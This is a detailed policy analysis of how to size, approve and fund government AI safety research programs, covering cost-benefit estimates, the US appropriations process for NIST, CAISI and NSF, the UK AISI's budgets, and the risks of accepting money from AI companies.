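A budget for AI safety research is harder to size than one for car safety research, which has a stable product to test and a count of deaths to reduce. An AI model may be out of use before researchers agree on how to test it, and the worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened. A budget in proportion to past deaths would therefore be tiny, and using feared deaths instead could justify almost any amount.

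Budgets in other fields may also reflect something other than need. For instance, criminal settlements determined the size of the Gulf Research Program. Settlements twice as large would have doubled its budget, even though the Gulf's problems would have been the same.

Comparisons of this kind are more useful for individual budget items than for the total. A government planning a shared facility for testing AI agents could learn from the cost of staffing a crash-test laboratory, even if the total budget for car safety is irrelevant.

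### What cost-benefit analysis recommends

Cost-benefit analysis tries to estimate how much harm a budget would prevent and what preventing that harm is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, the danger comes once, at the end of ten years. Spending during those years lowers the risk, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the last.

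If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. US agencies use about $10 million for a life when they assess safety rules, and Americans consume an average of $56,000 a year, so the ratio is about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, multiplying them by 180 gives 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

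Jones chose those numbers as cautious minimums. In his full model, he keeps the 1 percent risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, and he gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

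| Change to Jones's main assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the main assumptions at random from ranges he had chosen. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. For instance, it is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent and his other main assumptions are unchanged.

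The 33 percent figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending on AI risk is pointless. He let the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate vary from zero to 99 percent, which is close to admitting that nobody knows. His comparison with Covid-19 doesn't help much. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think that was the right amount.

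These sums are also far too large to guide a grant program. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 8,000 times the example program's budget. Jones doesn't specify what the money would buy, and research grants could absorb only a small part of it.

His value of life can still be used to test whether a small program is worth funding. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $36 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 100 million. Many people who take the risk seriously would expect a decent research program to do at least that. But nobody could measure such a small change, and supporters of a badly designed program could claim that it passes the test as easily as supporters of a good one could. The calculation supports spending something on AI safety, but it doesn't help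 an official choose between $20 million and $200 million.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similarly high figure. Even with risks at the bottom of the range AI experts give, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe. Because they compare a future with the risk to one in which a good outcome is certain, their result is the most society should pay to remove the risk completely, which no research program can do. Jones's model is more useful for budgeting because it at least accounts for how much safety the money would buy.

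### The supply of researchers

By its third year, the example program would need about 120 postdoctoral researchers, 120 doctoral students, and professors to supervise them. It would also need 40 good new proposals every year. The Alignment Project found its first 60 by recruiting worldwide and across several disciplines. One country could probably find 40 once, but finding 40 every year would mean recruiting heavily from other fields. Bengio and colleagues want safety's share of AI research to rise from 1–3 percent to one-third, which would require at least eleven times as much safety work if the field stayed the same size.

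When money grows faster than the number of people who can do the work, part of it goes into higher pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data and found that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because of this, conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an official expected 120 projects' worth of research, correcting for an error of that size would leave the equivalent of 80 to 92.

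Goolsbee also found that companies without government money have to pay the higher wages too, so they do less research of their own.

His estimates cover the whole American economy in an earlier period, so the percentages may not apply to AI safety. A $36 million program is too small to change what machine learning researchers earn, because AI companies largely set those wages. University pay scales also limit how far a grant can raise a doctoral student's stipend. The program is likely to raise pay most for the experienced alignment researchers whom Resolution and the companies are already trying to hire.

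The title of Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, states the choice. A project grant mainly creates demand for researchers, while a doctoral fellowship adds to the supply. But fellowships are slow, because a student who starts a doctorate in the program's first year will probably finish after the fifth, when the research questions may be quite different. Short retraining awards for mathematicians, economists and security researchers would add people sooner.

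It therefore makes sense to start below the intended size. If the agency made 20 awards in the first year, 30 in the second and 40 in the third, and paid for each in full up front, it would spend $18 million, $27 million and $36 million. Yearly spending would rise much as it does with installments, but the agency would not owe further installments on earlier awards. The growth has to last, however. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let growth slow, which made it harder for young scientists trained during the boom to fund their own research.

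An agency can tell from the proposals when its budget has outgrown the field. There is room for more money if reviewers think almost as highly of the lowest-ranked project they fund as of the top one, but there may not be if the same few professors keep winning. NSF's 2023 program barred anyone from holding a senior role in more than two awards over the program's lifetime, which stopped a few established groups from taking most of the money. Such a limit also exposes a shortage of researchers, because an agency with too few eligible applicants will struggle to spend its budget.

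### The House debate over CAISI

In June 2026 the House Science Committee had to choose a budget for CAISI with very little information to guide it. CAISI does most of its work in-house, so the committee was debating the size of a government office rather than a grant program, but anyone planning a grant program would recognize the difficulty.

Obernolte introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18. The version that the committee considered a week later, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), authorized $20 million a year for the center. Obernolte argued that this was too little for all the center would have to do, but he withdrew his amendment for $100 million and conceded that he didn't know the right figure.

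The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, was a co-sponsor. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he suggested that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the number to endanger the bill's progress. The committee then unanimously approved $20 million a year, which both the sponsor and the chairman thought was too low.

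A bottom-up estimate would have helped the committee. The bill would let the center hire at most 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, which is a little under $300,000. All 15 would cost less than $5 million a year in pay. Most of a $100 million budget would have to go to ordinary staff, computing, secure facilities and contractors, and the committee would have needed an estimate for each. Obernolte wanted to remove the cap on experts at the same time because, without that change, the center could not have used extra money to hire more of the people who are hardest to recruit.

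By July Obernolte was more confident, telling a hearing that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He cited the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed that week, as a reason for urgency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources and said that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a broader House bill would give the center $300 million over three years, which also averages $100 million a year.

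The figure is at least plausible compared with Britain's budget. According to the Associated Press story, CAISI's current $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, so AISI's budget is around $80 million. But AISI also gives grants, and nobody has shown that its budget is the right size either.

The House bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study how much funding the center needs. Requiring the study to be finished before the second year's funding is released would have been a sensible response to Obernolte's uncertainty. A new grant program can find out how much it needs more easily, by running a modest first round and counting the good proposals it had to turn down.

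## Getting the money approved each year

A US agency that wants $36 million a year for a new safety program usually waits about two years before it can award the first grant. Congress then has to approve the money again every year.

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Agencies deal with three years' budgets at once. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June briefing by two NIST officials, put the agency's plan for spending its 2026 money, the 2027 bills in Congress, and the administration's first work on 2028 on one timeline.

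### From an agency's proposal to a spending plan

NIST sends its proposal to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to the secretary's priorities and submits it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB assembles the president's budget. OMB and the White House science office also tell agencies in a memo which kinds of research the president favors. If OMB rejects a new program, the president's budget won't include it, but Congress can still add it.

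Congress divides agency funding among 12 annual bills. NSF and NIST are in the bill for commerce, justice and science, where they compete with the FBI, NASA and the Census Bureau. The 2026 bill came to $82.6 billion, and the White House asked for 9 percent less for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The Census Bureau needs a large increase to prepare for the 2030 census, which leaves less money for new programs. DARPA's money comes from the defense bill, where a safety program competes with other defense programs.

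| Step | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Agency proposal and White House review | 2025 to early 2026 |
| Budget request to Congress | Due February 2, 2026; arrived April 3 |
| House committee bill | Subcommittee stage on April 30, 2026 |
| Senate committee bill | Draft published November 12, 2026 |
| Final law | Due by October 1, 2026; not passed by November 30 |
| Agency spending plan | After the final law |

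The date of the request comes from *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), a notice from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science associations. The Senate committee's draft appeared even later, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund, although its cover page still read "June".

The 2026 bill was also late. The fiscal year opened with a 43-day government shutdown, and the two chambers did not publish a compromise until January 5, 2026. The House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*). The president signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year.

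Even then, agencies could not simply start spending, because each had to give the appropriations committees a plan within 45 days, by March 9. Gates and Szakal's earlier *NIST Budget Update*, dated March 27, showed NIST's plan still under review within the executive branch. According to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026), NSF had made only 613 awards by mid-April, about a fifth of the usual number for that point in the year. Those awards totaled about a third of the usual dollar amount.

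A scientist who persuaded NIST to propose a new grant program in the summer of 2026 would therefore be asking for fiscal 2028 money. If Congress kept to its 2026 schedule, it would pass the law in January 2028, and the spending plan would follow in March. After a call for proposals and a few months of review, the first grants might go out in late 2028. An agency can move much faster if it funds the program with money it already has, as DARPA and NSF did with AI Forge, but then the program has less protection.

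### Bill text, explanatory statements and "up to"

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its science bill in November, along with an explanatory statement and a short summary. The bill text becomes law if it passes. It mostly gives lump sums for large accounts, such as the one that pays for nearly all of NIST's laboratories. The explanatory statement divides those sums among particular activities, so a program the size of CAISI is likely to appear only there.

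Section 4 of the 2026 act, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as the joint statement that House and Senate negotiators traditionally write. But such statements don't normally bind an agency as a law does. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children in the Southwest that it had paid for out of a lump sum. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the decision, because Congress had never set money aside for the program in law.

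Agencies usually follow the statement anyway, because the committees that wrote it decide the next year's budget. A legislator who wants more certainty can put the amount in the bill text, or have the bill text incorporate part of the statement. The draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) uses the second method for economic development grants. It provides $357.8 million for the purposes and amounts in a named table in the explanatory statement, which would make the table binding. Congress could do the same for a list of AI safety programs.

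The words before a sum matter as much as its location, because "not less than" sets a minimum, while "up to" and "not to exceed" set a maximum. The Senate draft reserves not less than $16.4 million for enforcing certain trade duties against China, and limits the same agency to $294,300 for official entertaining abroad. The agency would break the law if it spent only $10 million on enforcing the duties, but it would not have to spend anything on entertaining.

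For fiscal 2026, the explanatory statement provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million of NIST's money for CAISI. Under those terms, NIST could have spent $70 million on AI if it had found the extra money elsewhere in the account. It could also have given CAISI only $2 million.

People who work on these budgets sometimes mistake a guaranteed minimum for a limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the money, described the $55 million minimum as "up to" $55 million in its website notice on the bill.

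### CAISI's budget for 2026 and 2027

NIST's figure for CAISI in 2026 is $11 million, not $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* also gives $56 million for all of the agency's AI work, $1 million above the $55 million minimum. Subtracting CAISI's share from the total leaves $45 million with either set of figures, so the extra million probably belongs to CAISI.

The $11 million figure is harder to reconcile with a ceiling of $10 million. Congress provided the $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the center, so NIST may have added it to $1 million that the center already had. Rounding could also explain part of the gap. For most purposes, "about $10 million" is accurate enough.

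The White House asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, an increase of $17 million. NIST's total AI budget would rise by the same amount, from $56 million to $73 million, so its other AI work would get no increase. The AI budget would fund 34 more positions. The AI increase was the only program increase in NIST's request, which cut funding for quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and most other research.

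NIST's total would fall from $1.85 billion in 2026 to $854 million, but the 2026 total included $663 million in earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. Without the earmarks, the cut would be 28 percent. Earmarks also made up nearly all of the apparent 60 percent increase in NIST's total in 2026, while the money for its own laboratories fell by $13 million.

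Gates and Szakal say CAISI would use the increase to test commercial AI systems (including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats), analyze leading Chinese models, and assess the state of AI progress. They mention collaborative research but no grants.

On April 21, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent House appropriators a letter with 26 signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the safety research group FAR.AI. The signatories asked Congress to increase funding for NIST, including its work on AI testing and interpretability. They cited the $55 million and $10 million from the year before but did not request a specific amount.

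A draft of the House bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated April 24, so appropriators had probably settled many of the figures by the time they received the letter. The signatories may have made the same case in private earlier. The letter might have been more useful if it had arrived in February and proposed exact wording, such as "not less than $28 million for CAISI, of which not less than $10 million shall be for research grants".

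The House committee's report on the bill provided "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI, with no minimum. This is more than in 2026 but little over half of the request. Quantum science is also an administration priority, and the report gave it "not less than" its 2026 level of $90 million, although the White House wanted to reduce that to $62 million.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) also directed NIST to run a grant program on hardware security for AI chips and on ways to verify where the chips are. The money would come from CAISI's $15 million, but the committee did not specify how much should go to the grants. If the center's existing work still cost $11 million, at most $4 million would be left. The committee also asked NIST for a security framework and for guidance on open-source models, both within 180 days, and set no amount for either. The chip grants could help prevent misuse of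 AI by making smuggling harder, but they would not support most of the research in the Alignment Project or NSF's 2023 program.

The House would give NIST $1.3 billion in total. Most of the increase over the White House request consists of new earmarks and a manufacturing program that the White House wanted to close. NIST's laboratories would get $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested and $118 million less than in 2026. CAISI's growth would come out of that smaller budget.

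In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, listed $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, White House | 2027, House committee | 2027, Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| NIST, total | $1.85 billion | $854 million | $1.30 billion | $1.1 billion |
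| NIST, without earmarks | $1.18 billion | $854 million | $1.03 billion | Not in summary |
| NIST laboratories, without earmarks | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million | Not in summary |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | $28 million | Up to $15 million | Not in summary |

None of the 2027 figures is final. The House Science Committee's choice between authorizing $20 million and $100 million a year would not change what CAISI can spend.

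### NSF and programs without a budget line

NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, 3.4 percent less than the year before, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 5 2026* (2026). The White House's request for 2027 would cut that by more than half. The House committee proposed a 20 percent cut, and the Senate draft proposed an increase of about 1 percent.

Congress had already rejected most of the White House's cuts to science for 2026, so the president's request is a poor guide to NSF's final budget. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Senate draft would also modestly increase NASA's science budget. NSF's final budget seems more likely to be near the Senate's figure than the president's, but the two committees' figures still differ by $1.8 billion.

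NSF's total budget doesn't determine how much it will spend on AI safety. The White House wanted NSF to concentrate what remained of its budget on AI, quantum science and the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. An agency could follow those priorities by funding AI tools for chemists and no safety research. The request would also abolish NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which is well suited to fund studies of how AI affects hospitals or banks. The Senate committee's statement rejects that plan, while the House committee's doesn't mention it, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

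A $36 million safety program would take up half a percent of NSF's main research account, which had $7.2 billion in 2026. If neither the law nor the explanatory statement specified an amount for it, NSF could halve the program's funding to pay for something else, and few people in Congress would notice.

A cut to the whole account would also fall disproportionately on such a program. If Congress reduced the account by 20 percent but protected half of it, the other half would have to shrink by 40 percent. A 40 percent cut would reduce the safety program's budget from $36 million to $21.6 million. At $900,000 per project, paid in full at the start, the program could make 24 new awards instead of 40.

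The House bill would also move science education into the research account. Education had its own $938 million in 2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Programs without a named amount would have to compete with science education for a smaller total.

A program with a named amount is harder to cut. Under the 2026 agreement, an agency needs the appropriations committees' approval before it can reduce a program, project or activity listed in the report, or move its money elsewhere. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, defines "program, project or activity" as any item with a dollar amount in the law or the accompanying reports. Agencies under that bill must list each such item in their spending plans, so the committees can see whether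 the money reaches it.

The 2026 agreement listed $30 million specifically for the National AI Research Resource within NSF. Supporters of a safety program of similar size could reasonably ask for the same treatment. However, wording such as "up to $36 million" would make the program visible without stopping NSF from spending much less on it.

Even when Congress approves a firm amount, the program depends on the agency to spend it. Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, reports growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying or redirecting money, or failing to spend it. The Senate committee has complained that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to NSF's directorates, and the committee's draft includes requirements to publish funding opportunities on time. For a safety program, a deadline for publishing the call for proposals might be as valuable as a slightly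 larger budget. Awards already made can also be cancelled, even if the program has its own budget line.

Congress may do better to leave a program unnamed. If it reserves $36 million for interpretability and researchers find a better use for the money a year later, NSF has to ask permission to redirect it. Congress could avoid most of that problem by funding "AI safety research" and letting NSF choose the topics. NSF might then be tempted to relabel existing work, so the statement would need to briefly define AI safety research as well as specify an amount.

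### What a continuing resolution does to a new program

Congress usually misses the October 1 deadline. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at close to the previous year's level. The current one cleared the House on September 1, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). It expires on December 11.

As of November 30, Congress had neither finished the 2027 bills nor passed an extension. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had reportedly suggested March 31, and some Democrats preferred February. Others wanted any extension to restrict spending on the war with Iran, so a shutdown remained possible.

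It would be the third lapse in federal funding in 2026. NSF and NIST avoided the first two, which began in January and February, because the president had already signed the bill that funds them. They have no such protection this time.

A stopgap is mostly a nuisance for an established program, but a new program has no previous funding level to continue. Stopgap laws also normally forbid agencies to start activities that had no money the year before. An agency may be able to argue that a new call for safety research belongs to work it was already funding, which is one advantage of a program without its own budget line. But a program that depends on a new sum from Congress, such as the chip-security grants in the House report, generally has to wait.

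Congress can write an exception, called an anomaly, into a stopgap funding bill. The White House has asked for several in the next one, including money for missile defense and fighting wildfires. A small research program would need a determined sponsor to get onto that list.

CAISI already exists, so it can keep working under a stopgap, but it can't expand. If the next stopgap lasts until March 31, the center will have spent about $5 million, half a year's funding at its 2026 rate. If Congress then approved the full $28 million, CAISI would have $23 million to commit in the remaining six months, more than four times its earlier pace. It would also need to recruit the extra staff in that time.

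NIST might not have to spend all the money by September. Its research account carried $81 million from fiscal 2025 into 2026, so some of the money can last longer than a year. Carrying money over would be better than rushing out a badly designed call for proposals. But when an agency asks for an increase, a skeptical legislator may conclude from a large unspent balance that the program doesn't need the money.

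An agency can also use the delay to write the call, recruit reviewers and accept proposals, as long as it warns applicants that awards depend on funding. Applicants may still spend weeks on proposals for a program that never receives a budget. Asking for a short expression of interest first would reduce the wasted work.

Stopgap funding sometimes lasts all year. In fiscal 2025, Congress kept most accounts in the commerce, justice and science bill at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million in both years. A grant program due to begin in 2025 with new money could have lost a full year even if no one in Congress had voted against it.

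The unfinished spending bills, like H.R. 6402, will lapse in early January. If the next stopgap runs into February or March, the new Congress will have to pass the 2027 budget, and its appropriations committees may have different members. They can start from the existing House and Senate drafts, but they don't have to keep CAISI's $15 million or NSF's increase.

### Britain's multi-year budgets and AISI's £120 million

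The British government plans further ahead. Every few years, a Treasury spending review sets each department's limits for several years. The 2025 review fixed budgets for day-to-day spending through the 2028–29 financial year and for investment through 2029–30. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but British researchers don't face shutdowns caused by budget disagreements between two chambers, because a government with a majority can count on winning the vote and an advance vote covers the first months of each year.

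This makes it easier to promise a three-year grant. AISI can plan a second call before the first one ends and hire the staff to supervise both. An American program that pays in installments has no guarantee that Congress will fund the next one.

However, the multi-year limit applies to the department as a whole, so ministers can move money within it. They can also abolish the department, as they did with AISI's parent department. Britain has no equivalent of the appropriations committees that refused the White House's cuts to NSF. A British program is safer than an American one from deadlock in the legislature, but less protected from changes in government policy.

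So far the changes have favored AISI. A government package in October 2026 included £120 million more for the institute. Even if spread over four years, that would be £30 million a year, more than twice what the White House wanted to add to CAISI's annual budget.

But AISI's own research and testing could use much of the increase. If a quarter of the increase went to grants, that would fund about 67 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 each.

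The Alignment Project's £27 million, some of it foreign and private, isn't a reliable guide to how AISI will divide the new money. Comparisons of national grant budgets should count the £120 million as support for AISI, and add to the grant total only what the institute commits to specific funding calls.

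## Accepting money from AI companies and foundations

Between July 2025 and February 2026, new partners helped raise the Alignment Project's funding from £15 million to £27 million, so AISI could enlarge the project without waiting for a Treasury spending review. The largest announced contribution came from OpenAI, whose models are among those that alignment researchers study.

Outside money lets a program pay for more research sooner. Companies can also supply computing power and access to models that a government can't easily buy. But a company that pays for research may influence which questions scientists ask, who wins the grants and what the winners publish. Even if it doesn't, the public may trust the results less.

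### Why programs take the money, and why companies offer it

Before OpenAI joined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found more promising proposals than it could afford. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), enough for about 12 average-sized projects. This was nearly half of the £12 million in new funding that AISI announced with its first 60 awards.

OpenAI argued that the leading companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that foundational research would matter even more if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. The company probably also benefits from the good publicity of a grant to a government program, and some of the researchers may later apply for jobs at OpenAI.

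Companies can also pay outside researchers without involving a government. AI developers and foundations set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google. One advantage of a public program over an industry fund is that its judges don't answer to the companies, but it could lose that advantage by accepting their money on the wrong terms.

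A US agency needs permission from Congress to keep a gift, because money from outside normally has to go to the Treasury. NSF has that permission, but its governing statute lets it accept only donations with no restriction other than that they serve the agency's general purposes, except for gifts for certain prizes. A donor that demanded a vote on awards would probably violate that condition, though in practice donors can choose which program to support.

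### Cash, computing credits and investment

A program's total can combine cash with non-cash support. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the Alignment Project, lists up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for researchers but does not specify whether they were part of the project's £15 million. If they were, and AISI used them all, the later total of £27 million would include at most £22 million in cash, and the average cash award would be below £370,000 instead of about £450,000.

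Credits are worth less than cash to most researchers, because researchers can't pay salaries with them. They probably cost AWS less than their face value, since the price of cloud computing includes a profit and some of the machines might otherwise sit idle. A program that receives mostly credits can support large experiments more easily than theory, whatever its published priorities.

Credits for a company's own models create a closer tie. The company can see what researchers ask the model to do, and its terms of use may forbid the attacks needed to study robustness. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and AWS would provide computing resources.

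The Alignment Project also offers venture capital to companies that apply. Private investors provide the money in exchange for a share of the company, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). These investors need the company to make a profit, so a start-up may have to keep secret a method that a university team would publish.

The UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names 14 backers besides AISI but gives a sum only for OpenAI. CIFAR separately announced C$1 million. These announcements don't give enough information to work out how much of the £27 million is British public money.

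### Who chooses the winners

| Program | Announced outside money | Private funders' part in selection |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's program on fairness in AI | About $10 million from Amazon | None |
| NSF's 2023 safety program | $5 million from Open Philanthropy | Could read proposals and reviews, but not vote |
| Alignment Project | £5.6 million from OpenAI, up to £5 million in AWS credits, C$1 million from CIFAR, other sums not announced | May score applications by their own criteria |
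| 2026 call on multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million from all partners together | Not stated in the announcements |

NSF has the clearest rules for accepting outside money. NSF and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years on research into fairness in AI, and NSF alone chose the grant recipients (Nextgov, *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021).

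Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for its 2023 safety program, a quarter of the planned $20 million. NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, would "only observe", and their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

But the two foundations could read the proposals, the reviews (without the reviewers' names) and the panels' summaries, and NSF agreed to share the grantees' progress reports with them. This access helps a foundation find good researchers, and the foundation could also fund projects that NSF turned down. But applicants had to show their unpublished ideas to a private funder, and someone who had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy might have hesitated to apply.

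The Alignment Project gives its partners more power. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A panel independent of the AISI scientists who advised the applicants also assesses full proposals. AISI and its partners can remove an applicant who fails their background checks. The guidance does not specify which funders scored applications in the first round, how much their scores counted, or whether a company could score a proposal to test its own model.

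OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the selection process. This claim is plausible for the first round, because applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI paid for projects that AISI's reviewers had already assessed. The claim does not cover Anthropic and AWS, which had supported the program since its launch.

Letting a funder score applications can be reasonable. CIFAR's money went to four projects in Canada, and Canadian taxpayers, who help fund CIFAR, might object if it went elsewhere. A program could let public bodies favor their own countries' researchers without giving companies the same right. AISI's published rules don't make this distinction.

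### Who chooses the questions

A funder can shape the results by helping to write the call, even if it never sees an application. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents built by different organizations interact. Google DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that studies cooperation among AI systems. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is also supporting the call.

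Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and individual awards can reach $1 million over one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Neither announcement lists each partner's contribution or the people who will choose the winners. ARIA is a public agency, so British public money may be funding a competition that a private American foundation runs.

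Funders' influence on what gets studied is easier to see. Schmidt Sciences names three papers that inspired its call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The call excludes technical work on inequality between people who can deploy powerful agents and people who can't. Schmidt Sciences regards that as a separate agenda, which is a fair reason to exclude it, but a large AI company might also prefer to avoid the subject.

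The call's infrastructure section asks researchers to test and strengthen existing rules for communication between agents, such as A2A, and treats replacing them as less practical. Google created A2A in 2025 and later handed it to the nonprofit Linux Foundation. A company that wanted only flattering research would be unlikely to invite scientists to attack a system it had designed. But a researcher who thinks A2A should be replaced would have trouble fitting that view into this call.

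A donor can also steer public money by choosing the subject of a program it helps fund. If the government paid the other $15 million of NSF's 2023 program, it spent three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's offer may have persuaded NSF to start a program that safety researchers badly wanted. A foundation whose goals are less scientific could steer public money in the same way.

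Advisers are a less visible source of influence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks the Alignment Project's advisers to guide its direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first 60 awards. These ties don't show that anybody acted improperly, and AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest during selection. Most experts in such a small field have ties to a company or an applicant. Still, AISI could easily publish which advisers stayed out of which decisions.

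### Evidence from medicine

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, so medical researchers can compare those trials with others. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

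Part of that gap may be innocent, because companies tend to test drugs they already expect to work. But the sponsored studies were generally no worse on standard checks of method, so a reviewer who looked only at method would miss any bias. Bias can enter, for example, when a company compares its drug with a weak alternative or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished.

Sponsors also affect what researchers study. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in 2018 and found that companies favored research on products and activities they could sell. A reader could not detect that pattern from a single paper, even if all its results were correct.

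The drug trials are most relevant to AI safety when a company pays researchers to test its own model. A team that wants another grant might choose an easy test or describe a serious fault as a minor limitation. This risk is smaller with a theorem, because other mathematicians can check the proof. A public program could therefore accept OpenAI's money for mathematics and refuse it for tests of OpenAI's models. The company could still draw scientists toward the mathematics it found most useful.

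### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry faced a similar problem in 1980. The EPA was setting limits on exhaust fumes, and each side had reason to distrust studies the other had paid for. Together they established the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that studies how air pollution affects health. It typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the world's vehicle makers, according to its *HEI Sponsors*, and other organizations pay for special projects.

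An independent board oversees two committees of scientists. One committee, rather than either sponsor, selects the studies and supervises them. The other, which has no part in the selection, reviews the finished reports. The institute publishes its results whether or not they suit the sponsors, and it does not recommend policies.

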